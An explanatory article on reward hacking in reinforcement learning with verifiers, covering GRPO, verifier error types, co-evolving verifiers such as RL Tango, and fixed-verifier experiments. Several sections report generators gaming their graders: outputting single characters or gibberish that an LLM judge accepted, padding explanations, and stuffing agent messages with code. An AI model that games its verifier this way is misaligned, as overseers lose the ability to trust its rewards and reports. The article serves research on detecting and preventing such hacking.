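# Training the generator and the verifier together in reinforcement learning: RL Tango, ANCORA and other methods against reward hacking

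## Reinforcement learning with a verifier, and how reward hacking arises

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it widely to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often score an attempt by comparing the final answer with an answer key or by running the program against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

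The generator, also called the policy, is the model that learns to solve the tasks. The verifier judges the generator's output and so sets its reward. In most training runs the verifier is fixed, and the generator can then learn to satisfy it without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Several recent methods address this by changing the verifier, or the problems it judges, during training. *RL Tango* (2025) trains the verifier by reinforcement learning alongside the generator, although a fixed answer key still scores the generator's final answers. *ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) keeps the verifier fixed and trains one model both to write new problems and to solve them.

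### One round of training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) splits a round of training into four steps. First, the generator writes several answers to a question. The answers differ because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, weighted by its own probabilities. Second, the verifier gives a verdict on each answer, which becomes a reward, usually 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Third, the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the others. Fourth, it changes the generator's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more probable and the rest less probable.

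For the comparison step most systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second large model that predicts how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell whether an answer did better or worse than expected. GRPO saves that cost by taking the group's own average as the expectation. For answer *i* in a group of *G* answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is:

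```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

Suppose the generator writes five answers and the verifier accepts the first two, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.4. The squared distances from the mean are 0.36 for each accepted answer and 0.16 for each rejected one. These average to 0.24, so the standard deviation is about 0.49. Each accepted answer therefore has an advantage of 0.6 / 0.49, about +1.22, and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.4 / 0.49, about −0.82. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a stronger push when the advantage is further from zero.

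If the verifier had accepted only one of the five answers, that answer's advantage would have been +2.00 and the other four would have had −0.50 each, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all five had passed or all had failed, every advantage would be zero and the generator would learn nothing from the question. Some systems change the denominator. Yang, for example, divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −1 for the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Implementations also tend to cap how far a single update can move the generator, and many add a KL penalty for drifting from a reference copy of it.

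The formula above assumes an outcome reward, which is one score for the whole answer. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step eight, every token gets the same negative advantage, including those in the seven good steps. Step rewards score each step separately. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, the algorithm normalises all the step scores in a group together, then gives each token an advantage equal to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. For example, if a three-step solution has normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5, the tokens in the first step get −0.5, those in the second −1.0 and those in the third −1.5. The two good steps still lose probability because a mistake followed them, but the faulty step loses the most.

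### What can serve as a verifier

A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, either by matching text or by a symbolic comparison that can treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. A program-based verifier runs generated code against unit tests or passes a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. ANCORA uses a program-based verifier called Verus, which checks whether a program meets a formal specification.

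The other two kinds of verifier are neural networks. A scoring model reads the question and the answer and returns a number. A generative verifier, also called an LLM judge, writes an assessment that ends with a verdict such as "Correct" or "Incorrect". Either can judge whole answers or single steps, and a model that scores steps is called a process reward model.

All of these verifiers make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right output that it rejects. Rule checkers tend to produce false negatives. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, whereas a language model acting as judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Unit tests tend to produce false positives, since a program can pass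 every test and still fail on untested inputs. These are only tendencies. The survey also includes a scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

*RL Tango* argues that text-writing verifiers are harder to exploit than scoring models because their verdicts vary from one sample to the next, while a scoring model gives a fixed number. The evidence for this is mixed at best. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, simple patterns fooled text-writing verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, while scoring models resisted them. Randomness alone should protect only to the extent that it lowers the average acceptance of a trick, since the generator samples many answers and learns from the average.

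### True reward, proxy reward and hacking

The true reward is the score a fully correct judge would give, while the proxy reward is the score the training verifier gives. The update uses only the proxy reward. Researchers can rarely observe the true reward during training, because with a fully correct judge they would not need a less accurate verifier. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers, where the right answer is easy to compute, and deliberately added errors to the verifier so that they could plot both rewards side by side.

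What counts as a false positive depends on what the designer wanted to reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the true reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, then a correct final answer reached through a faulty argument is a false positive.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of possible policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

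```
J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)   and   J_true(π) > J_true(π′)
```

where J is the expected reward. In words, some change of behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy pays only for the attic, then cleaning the attic alone earns 1 on the proxy and 1 in truth, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 on the proxy and 2 in truth. A robot that switched from the second plan to the first would look better and do worse. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom, no such pair of plans exists, although the proxy still ignores the kitchen.

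Such omissions are generally no longer safe once the set includes every randomised policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is then unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this definition is too strict to separate good proxies from bad ones, and that a useful one needs a threshold for how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking. Researchers who train language models mostly use the term for actual hacking, not the possibility of it. They mean that the generator's reward rises because the verifier accepts outputs that do not do the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues give a clear example. Models that should have stated a rule for which trains go east instead listed each train's direction, and the verifier accepted the lists because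 it checked only the directions.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the 2022 definition to a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The proxy reward is then the probability of acceptance, which counts correct answers and hacks alike. If acceptance rises from 50% to 70% while the share of hacks among accepted answers rises from 10% to 50%, the reward increases even though correct answers fall from 45% to 35% of all answers.

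### The arithmetic of a hack

Take a verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a generator whose honest strategy gets the right answer 40% of the time. The honest strategy earns, on average,

```
0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41
```

Another strategy might never be right but produce outputs with some feature that the verifier mishandles, perhaps a confident opening phrase. If the verifier accepts these outputs 90% of the time, the strategy earns a reward of 0.90 on average, and training favours it.

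If the generator uses the trick in only 1% of its answers at first, the mean reward is about 0.415. In a large group, GRPO then gives a trick answer an average advantage of about +0.98 and an honest one about −0.01, so each update makes the trick more common. By the time the generator uses the trick in every answer, the proxy reward has risen from 0.41 to 0.90 and the true reward has fallen from 0.40 to 0.

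The verifier still accepts a correct answer slightly more often than the trick, at a rate of 0.95 compared with 0.90, but a real attempt at a hard problem often fails. With these acceptance rates, a generator that tries to solve the problems and has accuracy *p* earns an average reward of 0.05 + 0.90*p*, which exceeds 0.90 only when *p* is above about 94%. The incentive to hack should therefore be strongest on hard problems, which is where Helff and colleagues found most of the hacking.

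Reward hacking is hard to detect early from the verifier's error rate. When 1% of outputs use the trick, the overall false-positive rate is about 6.4%, close to the 5% rate for answers without it, but it rises towards 90% as the trick spreads. Rad and colleagues instead model training with random errors, which depend only on whether an answer is right. They find that the outcome depends on the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, which here is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. While that difference stays above zero, right answers gain on wrong ones, and in their model the noise only slows learning. The trick breaks the model's assumption because the error depends on something the generator can learn to produce. In the decimal-sum experiments of Egashira and colleagues, planting learnable false positives left some runs stuck below the accuracy of clean training and made others collapse,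 in some cases from a very low initial false-positive rate.

### Training the verifier too

Co-evolving training updates the generator and the verifier in the same run, each on the other's latest outputs. In the example above, an update might teach the verifier to recognise the trick and accept it only 10% of the time instead of 90%. The honest strategy's reward of 0.41 would then be the higher one, and the same GRPO updates that spread the trick would start to remove it. This works only while the generator still samples the honest strategy because, as Rad and colleagues note, this kind of training can only reweight answers that the generator already produces.

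Even without tricks, a verifier that judged a weak generator well may judge a stronger one badly, because the stronger one's mistakes look more plausible. *DeepSeekMath* raised this concern in 2024 and tried periodically retraining its scoring model on the generator's new answers, mixed with 10% of older data. Gupta and Joshi cite a study, done outside reinforcement learning, in which a verifier without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one.

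The most direct test is a frozen-verifier control, which repeats the co-evolving run without updating the verifier. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) includes one. The frozen verifier's combined false positives and false negatives rose as the generator improved, whereas they fell when both were updated. The generator also did worse on all five benchmarks with the frozen verifier. These results come from a single system, but they are what we would expect from the argument for co-evolving training.

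Updating a verifier can also make it worse. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studies a single model that uses the same parameters to generate and grade answers, so it can raise its reward either by answering better or by grading more leniently. In one run where the model learned from its own verdicts, it drifted towards approving everything. By step 400, its measured reward had risen, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%.

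A learning verifier therefore needs a source of labels that show whether its verdicts were right. Its own past verdicts are not enough. Moya and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about correctness, one cannot determine whether any hacks are present even from a complete record of a fixed verifier's decisions. Labels can come from answer keys, program execution, human judgement or majority votes among sampled answers, each of which has different weaknesses. *RL Tango* uses the answer key and rewards its verifier when the final verdict agrees with the key.

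## Experiments with a verifier that stays fixed

The argument for training the verifier is strongest if improving the verifier alone would raise true performance more than using a better generator, better data or more compute.

This is a stronger claim than the claim that bad verifiers cause reward hacking. A direct test would start from one baseline run, upgrade each of the four parts separately with similar resources, and compare the gains in true reward. The main experiments with fixed verifiers don't do this. Most change only the verifier, so they can show that it matters but not that it matters more than the other parts. RL Tango's frozen-verifier control and the Qwen team's coding results are also relevant, but they come from work that changes the verifier or the reward during training.

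Experiments with a fixed verifier need an estimate of the true reward. An early example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, used a separate "gold" reward model for this. According to Moya and colleagues, the loss of intended reward grew as optimisation against the proxy became stronger. Later studies replace the gold model with a stronger language model, a panel of such models, or a program that computes the true reward exactly.

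Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Aletheia* that a model's benchmark score after reinforcement learning reflects its earlier abilities and the optimisation process as well as the quality of the reward. Some models improve even when the rewards are random. Comparing two runs that differ only in the verifier is therefore more informative than looking at benchmark scores alone.

### A better verifier compared with more data and compute

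*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the binding-constraint claim. It first measures how well rule-based verifiers grade mathematics answers. More than 99% of the answers these verifiers accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on a harder dataset, Skywork-OR1. They also rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger generators, so their errors could hold training back more as the generator improves.

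The researchers then built a hybrid verifier. Rules grade every answer first, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecks the answers that the rules reject. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with different verifiers and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Run | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 |
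| SimpleRL-Zoo (an earlier project with about a tenth of the data) | 53.2 |
| Rule-based verifier | 55.0 |
| Hybrid verifier, language model not fine-tuned | 57.3 |
| Hybrid verifier, language model fine-tuned for grading | 55.6 |

The hybrid verifier without fine-tuning added 2.3 points to the rule-based result. Training took 25.7% longer, but the gap in scores did not shrink as the runs used more compute. As a rough comparison, moving from SimpleRL-Zoo's dataset, which had fewer and easier problems, to the larger and harder one added only 1.8 points with the same base model.

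In these runs, a better verifier improved the score slightly more than using ten times as much data did, as the claim predicts. But the margin is only half a point, and the runs came from different projects, so other differences in training could explain it. The comparison also does not include a larger generator. Training with the flawed rule-based verifier had already produced 14.0 of the 16.3 points that the best run gained over the base model, so most of the gain did not depend on a better verifier.

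The verifier seems to matter more where it makes more mistakes. On WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general science questions, the rule-based verifier accepted only 47% of correct answers, and the gap between it and the hybrid verifier widened to 3.6 points.

### When a more accurate verifier does worse

Huang and colleagues next tried to improve the hybrid verifier by fine-tuning its language model to grade answers. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned model recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Based on these results, it should have been the better verifier to train against.

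To check for hacking, the researchers generated answers to 1,000 training queries at each checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade them as a reference. GPT-4o had agreed closely with human graders in a separate check (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The fine-tuned verifier's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's for about 450 iterations. Then the verifier's reward rose sharply, and by the end of the run GPT-4o's had fallen steeply. The generator had learned to output a single character such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. Even the run's best checkpoint was barely better than the rule-based result. With the rule-based verifier, and with the hybrid without fine-tuning, the two rewards did not diverge.

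The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning made the verifier easier to fool. Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers directly on 471 problems, using 13 kinds of nonsense or manipulative answers. Empty symbols fooled the original model 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned one 29.5%. For gibberish, the rate fell from 20.8% to 10.6% after fine-tuning. The original model had similar weaknesses, but the generator trained against it did not exploit them.

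Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to exploit the verifier. It may also have been luck, since a generator can only reinforce a trick it happens to produce. If either explanation is right, one run without reward hacking is weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

A verifier called xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, was harder to fool. The main types of attack fooled its 3-billion-parameter version at most 1.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues trained a generator against it, the reward from xVerify stayed within 0.004 of the reward from GPT-4o throughout. They recommend verifiers of this kind because there is no intermediate reasoning for an attack to steer.

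Gupta and Joshi cite the attack tests, which are evidence against *RL Tango*'s argument for verifiers that write text. However, this version of xVerify is also more accurate than the fine-tuned verifier and twice its size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of written reasoning. Fine-tuning alone cannot explain the earlier collapse either, because xVerify's developers also fine-tuned it for grading.

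### Weak and strong verifiers on the same rubrics

Another way to improve a fixed verifier is to use a stronger model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried this on open-ended medical and science questions. Each question comes with a rubric of weighted criteria, and the verifier decides whether an answer meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third criteria gets 0.7.

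The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. All the main runs used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator, with identical training settings. The researchers estimated the true reward using a panel of three more capable models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

Every 25 iterations, they looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated an exploitation rate:

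```
exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three judges reject)
                    / (weight of all new credits)
```

Counting only new credits leaves out what the generator could already do and shows what training is currently teaching it. A credit counts as wrong only if all three judges reject it, so the measure probably undercounts wrong credits.

| Training verifier | Questions | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that were wrong during training |
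|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 4.8% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The same difference appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. With the weak verifier, the generator's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still rising at the final checkpoint, where it reached 0.316.

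Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about two to four times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, and during training about seven times as many. Testing the verifiers on the original model's answers therefore understated the difference between them. Both made nearly the same kinds of mistake. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one, each in roughly a third of the cases.

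Larger generators did not reduce hacking. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with GPT-4o-mini and generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Since upgrading the verifier did reduce hacking, this result partly supports the binding-constraint claim. But a larger generator might hack just as often and still give better answers, so exploitation rates are not enough to determine which upgrade is worth more.

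These results are also evidence that co-evolving training may be unnecessary. If a stronger fixed verifier removes most of the hacking, a developer could use one instead of training the verifier. But GPT-OSS-120B is substantially more expensive to run than GPT-4o-mini and has about 17 times as many parameters as the main generator. A developer training a leading model may not have a verifier that much stronger than its generator. The results are also provisional, because the researchers could afford only one run per configuration and their panel may make some of the same mistakes as the verifiers.

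Training with the strong verifier still had a problem that more accurate grading would not fix. On the medical questions, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained generator's answers for 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

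The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. A model that applied these rubrics perfectly would still reward padding. Better rubrics would count as a better verifier in the broad sense, because the rubric helps set the reward.

### Which verifier errors do harm

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly, without relying on other models. The generator has to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked an action. The policy is an ordered list of rules over ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the program can work out which features each decision depended on.

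The generator, a model with 4 billion parameters, cites the features it identifies as responsible for a decision. The exact reward is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation cites). If three features determined a decision, an explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. One that cites eight features, including the right three, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it scores about 0.55.

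The researchers designed seven types of degraded verifier, each with one realistic flaw. They trained the generator against each for 150 steps while the exact verifier also scored every answer. All the runs started from a true reward of 0.731. In the table, selection error is the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. Where the table shows two results, they come from runs with different random seeds.

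| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Full marks if the cited features are enough to fix the decision, however many are irrelevant | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks "allow" or "block" and ignores the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
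| Noise, 5% | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.030–0.048 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale policy | Uses a policy with one rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model, not a program, identifies the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

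The generator learned to pad its explanations when trained with the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers. In the first sufficiency run, the proxy reward on new cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The outcome-only verifier failed because the generator almost always chose the right word. Every answer in a group therefore got the same reward, and the generator learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

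Noise of 15% or more also did harm. Other researchers have found that training tolerates about that much noise when the whole answer gets one reward, but here the noise applied to each of ten features separately, so 15% noise corrupted about 80% of the explanations.

The verifiers with a stale policy, coarse categories or 5% noise, and the language-model judge, did little or no harm. They often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly. Ranking matters more than the exact score because the training algorithm, like GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average, so marking every answer down by 0.3 does not change the advantages. In one stale-policy run, the verifier's reward was 0.458 at the end of training, while the true reward was 0.840.

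Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, meaning the true reward lost relative to training with the exact verifier, in one formula:

```
damage ≈ β × (selection error) × (share of steps with any learning signal)
```

In their main experiment, β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. In the first sufficiency run, 82 of the 150 steps (0.55) had a learning signal. With the selection error of 0.208 from the table, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.208 × 0.55, or about 0.21, and the actual loss was 0.20. For the outcome-only verifier, the formula gives about 0.08, but the actual loss was 0.16. The match in the first run is only illustrative because the researchers fitted β to these runs, using a second measurement of selection error on the training policies.

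The sufficiency verifier did less damage in ten further runs with different software, reducing performance by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The reduction was positive in every run, but clearly above zero in only seven.

The researchers could not explain the difference in size, but they found that the generator's starting ability mattered. When they gave one model, Phi-3.5-mini, more preliminary training, its starting score rose from 0.672 to 0.764 and the damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087. This fits Huang and colleagues' suspicion that a generator can exploit some flaws only if it is capable enough. It also suggests that the verifier limits the generator more as the generator improves. With the stale policy, however, replacing the verifier with a perfect one would have produced no measurable gain.

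### When reward rises while correctness falls

Moya and colleagues study mathematically how a fixed verifier's errors can reduce correctness. They model training as gradient flow, in which the generator's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises the reward fastest. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Because their verifier accepts every right answer, the probability of a right answer is p(1 − q). Its rate of change is

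```
(1 − q) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of q)
```

The first term is the correctness gained from higher acceptance, and the second is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks. Reward hacking occurs when the loss is larger. For example, when *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1, correctness falls if *q* rises more than 1.8 times as fast as *p*. Once *p* reaches 0.9 and *q* reaches 0.5, a slower shift towards hacks is enough to reduce correctness, because *q* only has to rise more than about 0.56 times as fast as *p*.

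To work out when *q* rises, Moya and colleagues define s_G, s_H and s_N as the gradients of the log-probabilities of right answers, hacks and rejected answers. Each gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes its group more likely most quickly. The hacked share grows if and only if

```
(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N)  +  q × ‖s_H − s_G‖²  >  0
```

The first term, called leakage, is positive when an update that favours right answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over right answers. The second term, called hack bias, arises because hacks also earn reward and so influence each update in proportion to their share. It is never negative, and it grows with *q* if the gradients stay the same, so more hacking can lead to still more. The hacked share falls when leakage is negative enough to outweigh hack bias.

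In simulations of a simple decision task, the initial share of hacks among accepted answers strongly affected the results. At 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

Hacks cannot be identified from the verifier's records alone, so Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted answers to get their true labels. Their method finds the change that would make the audited hacks less likely, then removes the part that would alter how fast acceptance is growing. Any reduction in hacks from this correction is therefore matched by an equal increase in right answers. They also prove that no correction based only on the verifier's records can guarantee fewer hacks without reducing right answers, because the same records are compatible with a case in which the hacks and the right answers are swapped.

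The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With auditing during training, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

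Almost all of the improvement in this task came from information about correctness, and more training against the original verifier would probably not have helped. However, the setup was favourable because the researchers planted the hack, included examples of it in the model's earlier training, and used audits that were always right.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They sample answers from the generator when it is given the rubric, then measure how much less probable those answers are without it. During training, this gap tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it stopped shrinking around the time the panel's reward peaked. The finding is consistent with the impossibility proofs because it relies on an extra assumption, that the generator writes better answers when given the rubric.

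An audit can also be as simple as a researcher reading the outputs. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned to exploit its verifier in a simulated phone environment with email, calendar and messaging apps. The verifier compares the agent's actions with a correct sequence, requiring exact matches for details such as email identifiers and using a language model to judge free text.

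In search tasks, where the only action to grade is the final message to the user, the agent began filling its messages with increasingly complex code. The judge accepted them even though they contained no meaningful answer. The researchers added a general check on message style and report that it stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking, but they give no rates from before and after the change.

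The Gaia2 verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were successful. Those attempts came from a range of models working on the benchmark, and were an easier test for the verifier than attempts by an agent training against it. In effect, the researchers updated the verifier by hand after the generator had found a weakness, and co-evolving training tries to automate such updates.

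### An accurate verifier can still teach badly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) shows that a verifier needs more than accuracy and resistance to tricks to train a generator well. According to Venkatkrishna and colleagues' summary of the result, even a perfectly accurate verifier can stall learning by making the objective almost flat, so that no change to the generator raises the reward by much.

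In Razin and colleagues' gradient-flow equations, each answer's contribution to the update depends on the difference between its reward and the generator's average reward. Suppose a verifier gives every right answer 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.50. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but the differences in reward are a hundredth of those from a verifier that gives 1 and 0. Without rescaling, the updates are also a hundred times smaller.

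GRPO avoids this problem because it divides by the group's standard deviation, but it still gets no signal from a group whose rewards are all equal. If the generator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and GRPO samples eight answers at a time, about 99.2% of the groups contain no right answer and give no signal even with a perfect verifier. By contrast, the outcome-only runs of Arunkumar and colleagues stalled because nearly every answer passed.

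On a hard problem, the generator could learn more from a verifier that gave partial credit for useful steps, even if that verifier judged final correctness less accurately, but partial credit would also give the generator more to exploit. Learning could also resume with the same verifier if the problems were easier or the generator already succeeded more often, because groups would then contain both right and wrong answers. In that situation, the data or the generator limits learning. ANCORA addresses the data by using problems written by a model.

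## RL Tango: a verifier trained by reinforcement learning alongside the generator

A verifier that scores individual steps can give partial credit even when every final answer is wrong. *RL Tango* trains such a verifier by reinforcement learning, alternating its updates with the generator's. People do not have to label steps, because the verifier's reward depends on whether its overall verdict agrees with an answer key.

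Researchers from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab presented Tango at NeurIPS 2025. They claim that training the generator and verifier together improves the generator's reasoning and makes the verifier harder to hack than a fixed one. Their experiments test the reasoning claim much more thoroughly than the hacking claim.

### How the two models take turns

Before reinforcement learning starts, RL Tango fine-tunes the generator on solutions that a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote for 113,000 mathematics problems. This teaches the generator to put each step between tags, so that the verifier can judge the steps one at a time. The verifier skips this stage and instead gets 40 warm-up updates, which teach it the output format and bring it to a reasonable accuracy before its verdicts affect the generator.

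Training then repeats a cycle of four updates:

1. The generator gets three updates. In each, it writes five solutions per question, and the verifier writes one assessment of each solution. An assessment contains a verdict on every step, "Correct" or "Incorrect", and a final verdict on the whole solution.
2. The verifier gets one update. This time the generator writes only one solution per question, and the verifier writes five assessments of it.

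The numbers switch because GRPO learns by comparing outputs within a group. It compares five solutions to one problem when training the generator and five assessments of one solution when training the verifier. RL Tango updates the generator three times for each verifier update because the generator improves more slowly. In the default run of 200 generator updates, the verifier gets about 67 updates after its warm-up.

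### The generator's reward

The generator's outcome reward is 1 if its final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The verifier affects the generator only through separate step rewards, not through its final verdict. In a solution with *K* steps, each step earns +1/K if the verifier marks it correct and −1/K if not. If every step is marked correct, the step rewards therefore add up to 1, regardless of the number of steps.

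Tango calculates an advantage from each kind of reward separately. The outcome advantage uses the ordinary GRPO formula. The step advantage follows the DeepSeekMath method, which sums the normalised step rewards from each token's own step onwards. Tango then mixes the two advantages using a weight α:

```
advantage = (1 − α) × outcome advantage + α × step advantage
```

Suppose a group contains three solutions (Tango's real groups have five). Solution A has two steps, both sound, and reaches the right answer. Solution B has four steps and also reaches the right answer, but the verifier rejects its second step. Solution C has four steps, makes a mistake in the third and reaches the wrong answer.

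The outcome rewards are 1, 1 and 0, so the outcome advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. The ten step rewards have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.278. The table shows the calculation of each step's combined advantage, with α at its starting value of 0.1.

| Step | Verdict | Step reward | Normalised | Step advantage | Combined advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Correct | +0.50 | +1.26 | +2.51 | +0.89 |
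| A2 | Correct | +0.50 | +1.26 | +1.26 | +0.76 |
| B1 | Correct | +0.25 | +0.36 | −0.36 | +0.60 |
| B2 | Incorrect | −0.25 | −1.44 | −0.72 | +0.56 |
| B3 | Correct | +0.25 | +0.36 | +0.72 | +0.71 |
| B4 | Correct | +0.25 | +0.36 | +0.36 | +0.67 |
| C1 | Correct | +0.25 | +0.36 | −2.16 | −1.49 |
| C2 | Correct | +0.25 | +0.36 | −2.51 | −1.52 |
| C3 | Incorrect | −0.25 | −1.44 | −2.87 | −1.56 |
| C4 | Incorrect | −0.25 | −1.44 | −1.44 | −1.42 |

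For step C3, the step advantage is the sum of the last two normalised rewards. Each is about −1.44, and their sum is −2.87 when calculated from the unrounded values. The combined advantage is 0.9 × (−1.41) + 0.1 × (−2.87), or about −1.56.

In this group, the answer key determines whether each solution becomes more or less likely, and the verifier affects only by how much. Solution B becomes more likely even though the verifier rejected one of its steps, but less so than solution A. Solution C goes wrong at its third step, which gets the largest penalty.

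During training, α decays exponentially from 0.1 to 0.001. By the end, the combined advantage is about +0.71 for every step in A and B and about −1.4 for every step in C, as in plain GRPO. If the decay takes the full 200 updates, α falls to 0.01 by the halfway point. The revised version of *RL Tango* calls this decay essential. It also reports that calculating the two advantages separately made learning much more stable than adding the rewards together first. This is because the rewards differ in scale. In a 20-step solution, each step reward is only 0.05 in size, while the outcome reward is 0 or 1.

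Even with an α of 0.1, the verifier can outweigh the answer key on long solutions early in training, because the step advantage is a sum of normalised step rewards. If every solution in a group has 17 steps and the verifier rejects half of all the steps, each normalised reward is +1 or −1. A solution whose steps all pass then has a step advantage of +17 on its first step, which contributes 1.7 after multiplying by 0.1. The outcome advantage contributes about 0.9 in a group with about as many right answers as wrong ones.

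The verifier also helps when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. Plain GRPO learns nothing from such a group, but Tango can still favor the solutions with more accepted steps. This may explain much of Tango's benefit on hard problems, although the RL Tango paper does not test this separately.

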